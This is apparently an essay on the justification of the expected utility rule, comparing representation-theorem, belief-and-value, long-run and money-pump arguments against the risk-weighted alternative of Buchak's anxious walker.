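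Samir Okasha, a philosopher of science, argued in 2016 that the right interpretation of decision theory depends on its use. For describing and explaining behaviour, he preferred to treat credences and utilities as psychologically real. For normative purposes, he thought decision theorists need the interpretation on which credences and utilities only represent preferences. The theorem doesn't explain why someone should average her actual desires instead of combining them in another way. If the numbers only represent her preferences, that question doesn't arise, and the theorist has to defend only the axioms. But someone trying to decide what to do may still have reason to ask it, and redefining the theory's terms doesn't answer it.

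### When two descriptions are equivalent

Zynda's example seems to threaten the realist more than the constructivist. If the same preferences fit credences of 0.8 and 0.2 on one scale and beliefs of 8.2 and 2.8 on another, the realist has to say whether these are two states of mind or one state described in two ways.

Zynda suggested that only what all such descriptions share is real. Meacham and Weisberg take this to mean that only the order of a person's degrees of confidence is real, so someone can think rain more likely than snow, but not *much* more likely. They object that the size of the difference matters too. Nobody has to stop and think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one takes longer. The natural explanation is that the difference in confidence is huge in the first case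 and tiny in the second. If only the order were real, it would also make no sense to say that one person is more confident of something than another is.

Edward Elliott, in the draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (2026), gives realists a better answer. If we lay a 3-metre rod and a 2-metre rod end to end, we add their lengths to get 5 metres. But we could also measure each rod by 2 raised to its length in metres. The rods would then measure 8 and 4, and we would multiply to get 32, which is 2 to the power of 5. Both methods describe the same fact about how the rods' lengths combine, but any physical law that mentions length has to be rewritten to fit the new scale. Elliott concludes that addition is meaningful on the metre scale even though we don't add on the other scale, so there is no reason to count as meaningful only what all the scales have in common.

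He applies this to decision theory under the name of *structural realism*. Two theories are equivalent if one can translate the models of each into models of the other while preserving two things:

- **Separate ingredients.** Each theory lets any permitted credences combine with any permitted utilities, and corresponding combinations produce the same preferences.
- **A uniform conversion.** For credences, and again for utilities, a single conversion turns every number in one theory into its counterpart in the other.

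Zynda's rescaled beliefs pass this test. "Multiply by 9 and add 1" converts every credence in the same way, and the change in the rule makes up for it. So the walker with beliefs of 8.2 and 2.8 is the same as the walker with credences of 0.8 and 0.2, much as a day can be both 20° Celsius and 68° Fahrenheit. Her beliefs don't really violate the laws of probability, because those laws have a counterpart on the new scale, where the two beliefs must add up to 11.

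Jones's two descriptions fail the test. One assigns the convertible a utility of 1 in both hot and cool summers, while the other assigns it 1.5 in a hot summer and 0.75 in a cool one. No single conversion can turn 1 into both 1.5 and 0.75, so the descriptions are rival accounts of his mind, and at least one is false. Elliott makes a similar point about attitudes to risk. The anxious walker, who squares her 70% credence in dry weather, may make the same choices as someone with a 49% credence, but on the usual reading she has an attitude to risk that the other person lacks.

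This gives realism the definite content it needed. The argument from the axioms still fails, because Jones's preferences satisfy them under both descriptions. Unlike constructivists, structural realists can say there is a fact about whether Jones thinks a hot summer is as likely as a cool one, but they have to accept that a complete record of his preferences might not reveal it.

The test also implies that the woman who values outcomes at 1, 4 and 16 isn't breaking the expected utility rule. Taking base-2 logarithms turns her values into 0, 2 and 4, and ranking by the average of these gives the same order as ranking by the geometric mean of the originals. By Elliott's standard, the two methods are ways of writing down the same theory.

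That seems right if her values show up only in her choices between gambles. But suppose she can also judge, without thinking about risk, that the step from 4 to 16 matters four times as much to her as the step from 1 to 4. The two steps are equal on the fitted scale, so the scale on which she averages doesn't measure how much the steps matter to her. For someone who already meets the axioms, the instruction to average her values therefore adds a requirement only if she has a measure of them that doesn't come from gambles. Ellsberg's older kind of utility would be such a measure, and von Neumann and Morgenstern built their theory to work without one.

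### Taking means to ends, or being consistent

Hampton (1994), in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, asked in what sense expected utility theory is a theory of reason, and found two different answers in the literature. David Gauthier and others took it to spell out the idea that reason is only instrumental, finding the means to whatever ends a person has. Savage, as she reads him, took it to be a "formal" account of reasoning rather than an instrumental one. As her title indicates, Hampton thought the theory failed as an account of reason.

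Her distinction helps explain why the argument from the axioms is so persuasive. Thoma notes that if utilities express a person's ends, maximizing expected utility sounds like a natural demand of instrumental rationality. But the axioms are formal conditions on preferences, and they support that demand only if the numbers that summarize preferences also measure ends.

It is also unclear what the instrumental idea demands when outcomes are uncertain. If the walker knew that it would rain, taking the umbrella would be the means to staying dry. When she doesn't know, no act is sure to bring the outcome she wants most. Buchak therefore treats what preferring the means to one's ends requires in such cases as a substantive question. According to expected utility theory, a person should prefer the act that does best on average, by her own judgment. The woman with the geometric mean could fully accept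 the instrumental idea and give a different answer. The axioms may even conflict with the idea. Someone who cares about the suspense of a second draw, or about a prize she narrowly missed, may have to violate them to get what she wants, unless the theorist counts these things as part of the outcomes.

Buchak suggests a way to bring the two readings closer. She proposes that consistent preferences involve consistency in what a person desires, in what she believes, and in how she connects both to her preferences between acts. Checking preferences against the axioms would then be an internal check on whether she is taking the means to her ends. This is an attractive account of inconsistency, since a person who violates an axiom has presumably gone wrong in at least one of these three ways. But Buchak concedes in a footnote, citing Zynda's example, that for a realist, faults in two of the three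 could offset each other and leave the preferences consistent. If so, a person who passes the check may still be choosing badly by her own standards.

Meacham and Weisberg favour what they call a modest response. They would defend the rule as philosophers defend claims in ethics, by giving the reasons for and against it and comparing its advice with considered judgements about cases. A realist who takes this approach gives up on proving the rule from consistency alone, but she can tell the woman considering divorce to ask how likely each outcome is and how much it would matter to her. The realist also has to explain why the woman should combine the answers by averaging, and axioms about preferences between acts can't provide that explanation.

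## Arguments that start from beliefs and values

Suppose the woman considering divorce has worked out how likely each outcome is and how much each would matter to her. She still needs a reason to combine the two by taking a probability-weighted average. Several philosophers have tried to give her one without relying on her preferences between acts. They take a person's credences and utilities as given and argue that the person ought to rank acts by expected utility.

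Peterson calls this approach *ex ante*, because the utilities come before the ranking of acts. Luke Muehlhauser argued for it on the discussion forum LessWrong, in *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory*. He wanted to state how much he valued outcomes and how likely he thought they were, and then use a theory to work out what to do. Like Peterson, he thought the usual theorems couldn't be used this way. Muehlhauser had found no published rebuttal of Peterson's work, and suggested Mikaël Cozic's 2011 review of Peterson's later book as perhaps the quickest introduction to that work.

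### Peterson's four axioms

Peterson's paper *From Outcomes to Acts* (2004) derives the expected utility rule without assuming independence or the sure-thing principle. Vaniver, who took part in the LessWrong discussion, counted six axioms in it, the first of which requires little more than that someone can state the problem. In his textbook *An Introduction to Decision Theory*, Peterson gave a simpler version with four. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, explains these informally:

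1. If every outcome of an act has utility u, the act has utility u.
2. If one act has a better outcome than another in every state, and each state is as likely under one act as under the other, the first act is better.
3. A theorist can redescribe any decision problem so that all the states are equally likely, without changing the utility of any act.
4. Given two equally likely states, some gain in one always makes up for a small loss in the other. The size of that gain depends only on the size of the loss, and not on how good the two outcomes were to begin with.

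To see how the proof works, take the walker who leaves her umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 80%. She gets a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. By the third axiom, we can divide the possibilities into five equally likely states, one dry and four wet. If we assume for the moment that a gain of 2 exactly makes up for a loss of 2, we can move utility from the dry state to the wet ones, two units at a time.

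| | Dry | Rain 1 | Rain 2 | Rain 3 | Rain 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one move | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After two | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| After three | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After four | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

No move changes the act's utility, by the fourth axiom. The last row has a utility of 2 in every state, so the act has a utility of 2 by the first axiom. The moves never change the total of the utilities across the states, so this method always gives that total divided by the number of states, which is the expected utility. Probabilities that don't divide into equal parts need an approximation.

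We still have to show that a gain must equal the loss it makes up for. Suppose a coin flip pays 10 on heads and 4 on tails, and a gain of 1.5 is needed to make up for a loss of 1. If we take 1 from heads and add 1.5 to tails, the prizes become 9 and 5.5. If we then take 1 from tails and add 1.5 to heads, they become 10.5 and 4.5. This gamble is exactly as good as the original by the fourth axiom, but better by the second, because both prizes are larger. If a gain smaller than 1 were enough, the same two moves would make both prizes smaller. Only an equal gain avoids the contradiction, so the coin flip is as good as 7 for certain.

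### The anxious walker and the fourth axiom

The anxious walker squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, so she values the coin flip at 4 + (1/2)² × 6 = 5.5. She accepts the first three axioms. She values a certain outcome at its own utility, she prefers an act that is better in every state, and splitting a state into smaller ones makes no difference to her. So the fourth axiom must exclude her.

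She accepts that gains can make up for losses. On this coin flip, she gives the worse prize a weight of 3/4 and the better prize a weight of 1/4. If the better prize drops from 10 to 9, she needs a gain of 1/3 on the worse one, and the new gamble is still worth (3/4 × 4⅓) + (1/4 × 9) = 5.5. But if the worse prize then drops by 1, she needs a gain of 3 on the better one. After both changes, the prizes are 12 on heads and 3⅓ on tails. Heads is better than at the start and tails is worse, so the second axiom doesn't apply and she faces no contradiction.

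Peterson's proof works against her only because the fourth axiom fixes how much gain makes up for a loss, regardless of which prize is worse. Vaniver thought this axiom looked circular. Peterson is trying to prove how to value an act with several possible utilities, and his earlier axioms cover only acts with one. The fourth axiom lets him shift utility between outcomes without changing the act's value.

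The objection that the axiom assumes the conclusion is mostly right. Strictly, it doesn't, because the axiom leaves open how much gain makes up for a loss, and the proof has to show that the two must be equal. But once the rate is the same everywhere, the only possibility left is to rank options by their average. A cautious person cares more about a loss when it makes the worst case worse, so she has no reason to accept a fixed rate unless she already thinks caution is a mistake.

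Peterson's defender can answer that utilities already measure how much things matter. If an extra unit mattered more to the walker when she was badly off, it would be more than one unit. This is a good answer to someone who values money less the more of it she has. But the anxious walker wants to raise the least she can end up with, which is a feature of the whole gamble. She doesn't claim that the unit itself matters more on tails.

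The axiom also excludes some people who do average. Carlsmith considers someone whose utilities can't go above 1. If a coin flip gives her 1 on heads and 1 on tails, nothing can make up for a loss on heads, because tails can't get any better. She can follow the expected utility rule and still violate the fourth axiom. Carlsmith concludes that the argument suits people who already think in units that are worth the same to them wherever they are added.

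*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* provides what is needed for a shorter derivation. In Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true. "I leave the umbrella" could be true with rain or without it, so if the weather doesn't depend on what the walker does, the desirability of leaving the umbrella equals its expected utility. But the anxious walker would reject the formula, because she values the news that she will face the coin flip at 5.5, not 7.

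### Buchak's third ingredient

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak argues that credences and utilities don't settle how to value a gamble. She imagines two people who would both take $50 over a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would get as much from the second $50 as from the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to treat both as if the second $50 were worth less to them than the first, which is wrong about Bob if utilities are real and independent of preferences.

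The explanation that fits Alice can't account for all ordinary caution either. Buchak cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Suppose someone would refuse this bet however rich she was, and that she maximizes expected utility with each extra dollar worth no more to her than the one before. Then the value of an extra dollar to her must fall by more than one eleventh with every $210 she gains, and these falls compound quickly. Rabin proved that she would also have to turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount of money, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious, although many people refuse the smaller bet.

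Buchak's alternative starts from another way of writing the usual formula. The expected utility of a gamble with two outcomes is the utility of the worse one plus the possible gain multiplied by its probability. For the coin flip with prizes of 10 and 4, this is 4 + (1/2 × 6) = 7. Buchak lets the agent replace the probability p with a weight r(p) that expresses how much a chance of doing better counts for her. With outcomes x₁, …, xₙ ordered from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

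u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(xₙ)) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r never falls as p rises, and it gives 0 for an impossible gain and 1 for a certain one. The formula gives ordinary expected utility when r(p) = p and describes the anxious walker when r(p) = p². She values a gamble with equal chances of 0, 4 and 10 at 0 + (2/3)² × 4 + (1/3)² × 6, or about 2.4, while its expected utility is about 4.7. Bob could use the same function, with utilities equal to dollars, and value the flip for $100 at 25. The formula also permits the choices that Allais devised.

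Someone choosing the best means to her ends has to decide what she wants and how likely each act is to bring it about. Buchak thinks she also has to decide whether to make sure of something fairly good or take a chance on something much better. Two people can agree on every probability and utility and still differ on this. Buchak allows that there may be good arguments for averaging, but they would have to show that r(p) = p is the only reasonable answer.

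This seems to me the right demand to make of a derivation from beliefs and values. 

It leaves the defender of averaging looking for an argument that a cautious person has some reason to accept.

### Repeating the gamble

The oldest such argument appeals to the long run. By the law of large numbers, if someone faces enough independent gambles, her average result will almost certainly be very close to the average of their expected values. If the anxious walker could trade each coin flip for a certain 6, she would do so every time, since she values a flip at 5.5. After 100 trades she would have 600, but keeping the 100 flips would have given her more than 600 over 99.9% of the time.

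She can accept this and stay cautious. By her own formula, the 100 flips taken together as one gamble are worth about 683, because the highs and lows mostly cancel out. So she should keep the flips if she knows there will be 100, and trade the flip for 6 if there will be only one. The long-run argument gives her no reason to treat the single flip differently.

Carlsmith presses this point with a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten lives on average. But someone who took it 100 times would still have a 37% chance of saving nobody, and many people will face such a choice only once. Repetition also doesn't help if the gambles succeed or fail together. Carlsmith imagines that the 1,000 people are saved only if certain digits of pi are all odd. If they aren't, a person could take the gamble forever without saving anyone. He makes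 the same objection to the idea that the long run can be made up of choices by many people with the same values. If they all work on deflecting an asteroid that has a 5% chance of hitting the earth, there is a 95% chance that none of their work was needed.

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, adds two objections. A series of choices can be good overall even if some of the choices in it are bad, so showing that the series is good doesn't show that each choice is. And a finite series never makes the better result certain, so to recommend it, the defender needs a principle for weighing a high probability of doing well against a small probability of doing badly. That principle can't be to prefer whatever will very probably turn out better. A bet with a 99.9% chance of winning $1 and a 0.1% chance of losing $10,000 will very probably leave a person better off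 than declining it, but it loses about $9 on average. Easwaran thinks that a principle able to handle such cases would amount to assuming the expected utility rule.

### Building a ranking from dominance

Easwaran's own construction starts from the principle that a person should prefer one act to another if it brings a better outcome in every state. Hardly anyone rejects this principle, but it ranks very few pairs of acts. To rank more, he looks for pairs between which a person should be indifferent. If she should prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, she should prefer A to C.

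He uses two main kinds of indifference. A person should be indifferent between acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, even if the outcomes occur in different states. She should also be indifferent between two acts whose advantages offset each other. They do if the states in which the first act is better are together as likely as those in which the second is better, and the difference in utility is the same size in all of these states.

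The coin flip with prizes of 10 and 4 is 3 better than a certain 7 on heads and 3 worse on tails, so a person should be indifferent between the two. A certain 7 is better than a certain 6 in every state, so she should prefer the flip to a certain 6. Easwaran proves that, when probabilities and utilities are numbers, steps like these yield every preference that the expected utility rule gives between acts with finite expectations.

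The construction has several advantages over the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage. Easwaran proves that his requirements are consistent with each other, instead of starting with consistency as a demand on preferences. The agent doesn't need actual preferences about thousands of imaginary acts, because the theory concerns the preferences she ought to have if she considered them. The theory can leave some acts unranked, such as joining the army and joining the priesthood, if their outcomes are too different to compare. It can also compare some gambles with infinite expected utility. A gamble that brings more than another in every state is better, even though their expectations are the same.

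Easwaran also improves on Peterson by ranking all the options, whereas Peterson aimed only to identify the best ones. But the anxious walker will object to the same step. She prefers a certain 6 to the flip because she doesn't think a gain of 3 on heads offsets a loss of 3 on tails. Easwaran claims only minor support for his principles, and stresses that a theorist can replace one without changing the rest. He suggests that a modified version might allow for sensitivity to risk. His construction shows clearly which assumption leads to averaging, but doesn't give the walker a new reason to accept it.

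### Values as estimates

Richard Pettigrew, in *Risk, Rationality and Expected Utility Theory* (2015), does offer a new reason. He treats the value a person gives an act as her estimate of the utility it will actually bring. Both estimates and credences can be more or less accurate, and credences are more accurate the closer they are to 1 for truths and to 0 for falsehoods. A result that goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows that if a person's estimate differs from her expectation, some other combination of credences and estimate is more accurate however things turn out.

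For example, the anxious walker gives heads and tails credences of 0.5 each and values the flip at 5.5. One way to measure her inaccuracy is to add up the squares of her three errors. Another person gives heads a credence of 0.26 and tails 0.74, and values the flip at 5.58.

| | Inaccuracy if heads | Inaccuracy if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Credences 0.5 and 0.5, value 5.5 | 20.75 | 2.75 |
| Credences 0.26 and 0.74, value 5.58 | 20.63 | 2.63 |

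The second person is more accurate whichever result occurs. No combination is more accurate on both results than credences of 0.5 and 0.5 with a value of 7.

This shows that something is wrong with the walker's combination of numbers, but not that she should raise her valuation to 7. The more accurate combination includes a credence of 0.26 in heads, which is absurd for a coin she knows to be fair. If she keeps her credences at 0.5, no other valuation between 4 and 10 is more accurate on both results, because moving it closer to one prize moves it further from the other.

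She can also reject the starting point. If someone asks her to estimate what the flip will bring, she can answer 7, and add that she wouldn't give up a certain 6 for it. Her 5.5 measures how much she wants the gamble, including its risk. Pettigrew would build such caution into the utilities of the outcomes instead, and he argues that the orthodox theory can then accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. He may well be right, but the utilities would no longer measure what Bob says he gets from each $50.

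### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, names the two readings of the rule that Buchak distinguishes. Under *primitive expectationalism*, people should maximize the average of values that don't depend on how they rank gambles. *Axiomatic expectationalism* requires only that their ranking satisfy the axioms.

The two views differ sharply about saving lives. Suppose someone cares only about how many people she saves and values each life equally. If the value of saving lives is proportional to their number, primitive expectationalism requires her to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people to a 51% chance of saving ten. Axiomatic expectationalism doesn't, because she could satisfy the axioms with a utility function that hardly rises after the tenth life. Tarsney thinks a complete theory of choice ought to settle this case. But primitive expectationalism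 also requires her to give up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of an astronomically large one, which he thinks nobody is rationally required to do.

Tarsney proposes relying on a weaker principle, stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first, even though the first is better if the coin lands heads, because both give a 50% chance of at least $1 and only the second gives any chance of $2. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed normative theory that permits choosing a dominated option. Buchak's formula also forbids it, so the anxious walker has to accept the principle.

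On its own, this principle puts few limits on how a person treats risk. It allows her to prefer a certain gain of 1 to an even chance of 3 or nothing, since the certain gain is more likely to reach 1. Tarsney's main idea is that this can change if she cares about a total that includes the gain and is unsure how large the rest of it is. For example, a person who wants the world to contain as much good as possible has only a vague idea of how much it already contains.

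Suppose her uncertainty about the rest peaks at her best guess and has tails that thin out exponentially, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the true figure is within about 7 units of her guess. If we measure totals from that guess, her chances are as follows.

| Chance of a total of at least | With a certain gain of 1 | With an even chance of 3 or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 93.9% | 94.1% |
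| 0 | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 8.0% |

The gamble is also more likely than the certain gain to reach every other level, so it stochastically dominates the certain gain. Even the anxious walker should take it, if this total is what she cares about. With a tenth as much uncertainty, the gamble would no longer dominate, because the certain gain would have an 82% chance of reaching 0 and the gamble only 74%.

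Tarsney proves that an option with a higher expectation dominates once background uncertainty is large enough, provided the uncertainty has exponential or heavier tails. The uncertainty must be much larger when the option's advantage depends on a tiny probability. With the shape used here, a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize, however large, can't dominate a certain gain of 1 until the range that contains half the probability is more than a billion units wide. So his principle can require people to take ordinary gambles with good odds while allowing them to refuse extreme long shots.

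This is the most promising answer to the anxious walker, because it doesn't assume that losses have a fixed weight in her overall valuation. But it applies only to agents whose choices add to a larger, uncertain total that matters to them. Someone who gives to charity may care about the total amount of good in the world, and an investor may care about her total wealth at retirement, most of which depends on things other than the choice at hand. The walker may just want to stay dry, in which case Tarsney's result gives her no reason to take the gamble.

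### Where the intervals could come from

All these arguments require differences in utility to be meaningful before anyone considers a gamble, so an order of preference isn't enough. Peterson moves units of utility between states, Easwaran compares differences in utility, Pettigrew measures the distance between an estimate and the truth, and Tarsney adds the result of a choice to a background total.

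Whether the woman who ranks gambles by their geometric mean satisfies Peterson's fourth axiom depends on the scale used. She finds 4 for certain as good as an even chance of 1 or 16. On her own scale, she accepts a loss of 12 on the better prize for a gain of 3 on the worse, which violates the axiom. On the fitted scale of 0, 2 and 4, the loss and the gain are both 2, so she satisfies it. She can't use the argument to judge whether her preferences are mistaken until she knows which scale measures how much the outcomes matter. If she takes the scale from her choices between gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, the argument no longer starts from her values.

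She might find the scale by introspection, as nineteenth-century writers supposed. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whom Tarsney cites as a defender of this general approach, has proposed counting the smallest increases in happiness a person can notice. That would give a unit, but it covers only happiness and assumes that all barely noticeable increases matter equally.

Vaniver thought that traditional decision theory had underestimated this part of the problem. He distinguished expected utility theory, a technique for finding the highest-scoring act, from decision theory, which should also help people discover what they value. The technique can't detect a badly chosen utility function. He mentioned the mathematician George Dantzig's attempt to calculate an optimal diet, which prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. In his view, beliefs and values "are not given, they have to be extracted", and psychologists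 have done most of the research on how to extract them.

Peterson proposed a method for deriving a person's utilities from how likely she thinks she is to choose each option. If she thinks she will choose salmon over tuna with a probability of 2/3, her utility for salmon is twice her utility for tuna. The method doesn't work when she is certain what she would choose, as most people are between $20 and $30. Peterson therefore compared each sum with a photograph of his late cat. Suppose he would choose $20 over the photograph with a probability of 1/4, $30 with a probability of 1/2 and $40 with a probability of 3/4. If the photograph has a utility of 1, the three sums have utilities of 1/3, 1 and 3.

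Wei Dai, another contributor to the LessWrong discussion, pointed out that these numbers imply a 3/4 chance of choosing $30 over $20, although Peterson had introduced the photograph because people are certain to take the $30. Even if the person were only 99% certain, the method would make $30 worth 99 times as much as $20 when the two are compared directly, but three times as much when each is compared with the photograph. Another commenter suggested using only the probabilities a person has before she works out her utilities. Wei Dai saw no reason to expect those probabilities to be consistent with each other in the way the method requires. His objection doesn't affect Peterson's four axioms, but it leaves them without the numbers they require.

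Some goods have an obvious quantity, such as the number of lives saved. Even then, Tarsney notes, valuing every life equally doesn't logically imply that saving 1,000 people is 1,000 times as good as saving one.

A more general source of the numbers is the way people trade one good for another. Tarsney's framework allows the numbers to come from a ranking of combinations, without gambles. Suppose the traveller has to choose a city and a hotel together. She finds Cardiff with a plain hotel as good as Bangkok with a fine one, and Bangkok with a plain hotel as good as Amsterdam with a fine one, so the better hotel makes up for each step between cities. If a trip's value is the city's value plus the hotel's, the two steps are equal, and Bangkok's value is exactly halfway between Amsterdam's and Cardiff's.

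This works only if a fine hotel is worth the same in every city and we add its value to the city's. The traveller's choices fit just as well if Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are worth 1, 2 and 4 and a fine hotel doubles the value of any trip. Now suppose someone offers to swap her guaranteed trip to Bangkok for a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam.

| | Value of Bangkok | Average value of the gamble |
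|---|---|---|
| Values that add (0, 1, 2) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Values that multiply (1, 2, 4) | 2 | 2.2 |

She should keep Bangkok if she averages on the first scale and take the gamble if she averages on the second. Her views about cities and hotels fit both scales equally well, so they give her no reason to use one rather than the other.

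## Arguments that breaking the axioms leads to sure loss

The arguments from beliefs and values all depend on a premise that a cautious person can reject. Sure-loss arguments start from something she already wants, such as money. They are meant to show that anyone who breaks an axiom would, in some possible situation, knowingly pay for what she could have kept for free. If they succeed, her own goals give her a reason to obey the axioms.

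### The professor and the dean

In 1955, Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example, which Gustafsson retells in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A professor can have a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank matters more to her than $500. But she prefers the assistant post to the full one, because it pays $1,000 more.

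She holds the contract for the full professorship. She pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. She preferred each new post to the one she gave up, yet she ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again. Such a series of trades is called a money pump.

The dean's scheme works only if she thinks a preferred post is worth at least a small fee and considers each offer without looking ahead to the next. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can work backwards from the last one. She would pay to exchange the associate post for the full professorship, so accepting the second offer would leave her with the full professorship and less money. She likes that less than the assistant post, so she stops after the first swap.

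Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz found a version that works against people who plan ahead. The dean announces three offers:

1. She can pay $20 to keep the full professorship, and he will make no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can swap it for the associate post, and he will then stop.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap it for the assistant post.

She would accept the third offer, since she prefers the assistant post to the full one. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her as an assistant professor. She would rather be an associate, so she would accept the second offer. This means that refusing the first offer would leave her as an associate professor. She prefers the full professorship to that even at a cost of $20, so she accepts the first offer and pays. If she had refused all three offers, she would have kept the full professorship for nothing.

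She now pays because she plans ahead. Since she pays at the first step, the argument works without assuming that she would still trust her own judgement after making a mistake. Arif Ahmed has proposed that she could refuse any option that may lead to a result she would have ruled out at the start. Gustafsson replies that this doesn't answer the reasoning that led her to pay. He also constructs a money pump with chance events in which both of her possible first moves lead to such a result.

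### A pump for the anxious walker

A person can avoid cyclic preferences and still break independence. The anxious walker, who squares the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, prefers a certain 6 to a coin flip for 10 or 4. Suppose an earlier coin flip decides whether she gets 10 or one of these two options.

| | First coin lands heads | First coin lands tails | Her value |
|---|---|---|---|
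| Safe ticket | 6 | 10 | 6 + (1/2)² × 4 = 7 |
| Risky ticket | a second flip, for 10 or 4 | 10 | 4 + (3/4)² × 6 = 7.375 |

The tickets differ only if the first coin lands heads, and in that case she prefers what the safe ticket gives her. Independence therefore requires her to prefer the safe ticket, but she prefers the risky one.

Suppose she holds the safe ticket, and a trader charges a fee worth 0.1 units of utility for each exchange. She pays the fee to swap it for the risky ticket, which is still worth 7.275 to her after the fee. If the first coin lands heads, she pays another 0.1 to replace the second flip with a certain 6. She ends up with 5.8 on heads and 9.9 on tails, when she would have had 6 and 10 without trading.

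This pump also fails if she looks ahead. She knows she would make the second exchange, so buying the risky ticket means paying for a gamble that yields either 5.8 or 9.9. She values that gamble at about 6.8, less than the safe ticket she already has, so she refuses to buy.

So the trader starts her with the risky ticket instead. He offers to make no further offers if she pays him 0.1 now. If she refuses and the first coin lands heads, he will let her swap the second flip for a certain 6 for free. She knows she would accept the swap, so refusing to pay gives her the same prospects as the safe ticket, worth 7, while paying leaves her with prospects worth 7.275. She therefore pays to avoid an offer she would be glad to accept. However the coins land, she has 0.1 less than if she had refused both offers.

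### Planning ahead and keeping to a plan

The walker can answer that she chose well. She knew what she would do if the coin landed heads, so she couldn't ensure that she would keep the risky ticket for free, and she took the better of the two results she could secure. Buchak and others have raised this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Ulysses, who expected the sirens' song to make him stay on their island. He had his crew tie him to the mast, which was humiliating but got him home, and was a wise choice given what he expected of himself.

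Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible once the walker has these preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, because they prevent her from getting the result for free. Unlike Ulysses, whose desires the sirens would change, she ranks the gambles in the same order throughout.

Edward McClennen proposed a different escape in 1985, which he called resolute choice. The walker decides at the start to refuse both offers, and sticks to this when the coin lands heads. She pays nothing and keeps a ticket worth 7.375 to her. Gustafsson asks how she manages to stick to it:

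- If she still prefers the certain 6 on heads but keeps the second flip, she acts against her own preference at the moment of choice.
- If she changes her preference to match the plan, she has given up one of the preferences that broke the axiom, and the argument has succeeded.
- If the plan makes her unable to accept, she has an option, like Ulysses' ropes, that the original problem didn't include.
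- If she cares about keeping to plans for their own sake, she is letting a past decision count after the reasons for it have gone.

The philosopher David Gauthier thinks an agent can have a reason to act against her preference, because she may do better by carrying out the plan than she would have done by never adopting it. Gustafsson answers that once the coin has landed, never having adopted the plan isn't one of her options.

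His answer depends on decision-tree separability, his name for the principle that only what a person can still reach should affect which choice is rational. The walker has grounds for rejecting it, because the 10 on tails was part of what made the risky ticket's one-in-four chance of getting only 4 acceptable to her. If that 10 stops counting once the coin lands heads, she loses her reason for accepting the risk. Independence already required her to ignore the same 10, because both tickets include it. Someone who rejects independence because of that requirement is unlikely to accept separability.

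The pump does show that rejecting it would commit her to remembering which prizes she had already missed, and sometimes turning down what she would otherwise prefer because of them. If she forgot about the first coin, she wouldn't know whether to take the 6. Many people will find this harder to accept than a violation of independence in a table of lotteries.

The economist Mark Machina offered an example in which prizes already missed do seem to matter. A mother has one treat, which she can give to either Abigail or Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose herself. Abigail wins the toss. The mother earlier preferred a toss to giving Abigail the treat, but she now doesn't want to toss again. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it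 without one.

But then the walker might also describe her outcomes more finely, and say that paying for what she could have kept is worse for her than an ordinary expense. If people could add any such detail, no series of choices would ever break an axiom. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational not to be indifferent between them. He thinks it is rational to care about fairness but irrational to care for its own sake about having been pumped. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal decision theory. The argument, which began from the agent's own ends, now needs a judgement about which ends are reasonable.

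### Hammond's decision trees

In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond argued for independence without relying on a loss of money. He considered how a person should act in a decision tree, a diagram of the choices and chance events ahead of her. He assumed she should act as she would if she chose once, at the start, among all the complete plans available. Combined with separability, this assumption rules out the walker's preferences.

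Suppose she gets 10 if a coin lands tails, and if it lands heads she can choose between a certain 6 and a second coin flip for 10 or 4. Comparing complete plans at the start, she prefers planning to take the second flip, which she values at 7.375, to planning to take the 6, which she values at 7. But if she considers only the remaining options after the coin lands heads, she prefers the 6. No choice she makes then can fit both rankings. Someone whose preferences satisfy independence never faces this conflict, because an outcome that two plans share doesn't affect which one they prefer.

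Thoma objects that the two conditions come from different ideas of what pursuing one's ends means. The first idea is that a person should always aim for the best prospect still open to her, which supports reasoning backwards from later choices. The second is that she should do well by her ranking of the prospects she had at the start, which supports choosing among complete plans. The walker who plans ahead satisfies the first idea, and the resolute walker satisfies the second. Gustafsson sees no reason to reject either standard. They never conflict for people who follow expected utility theory, and he thinks that anyone who has to violate one of them is irrational.

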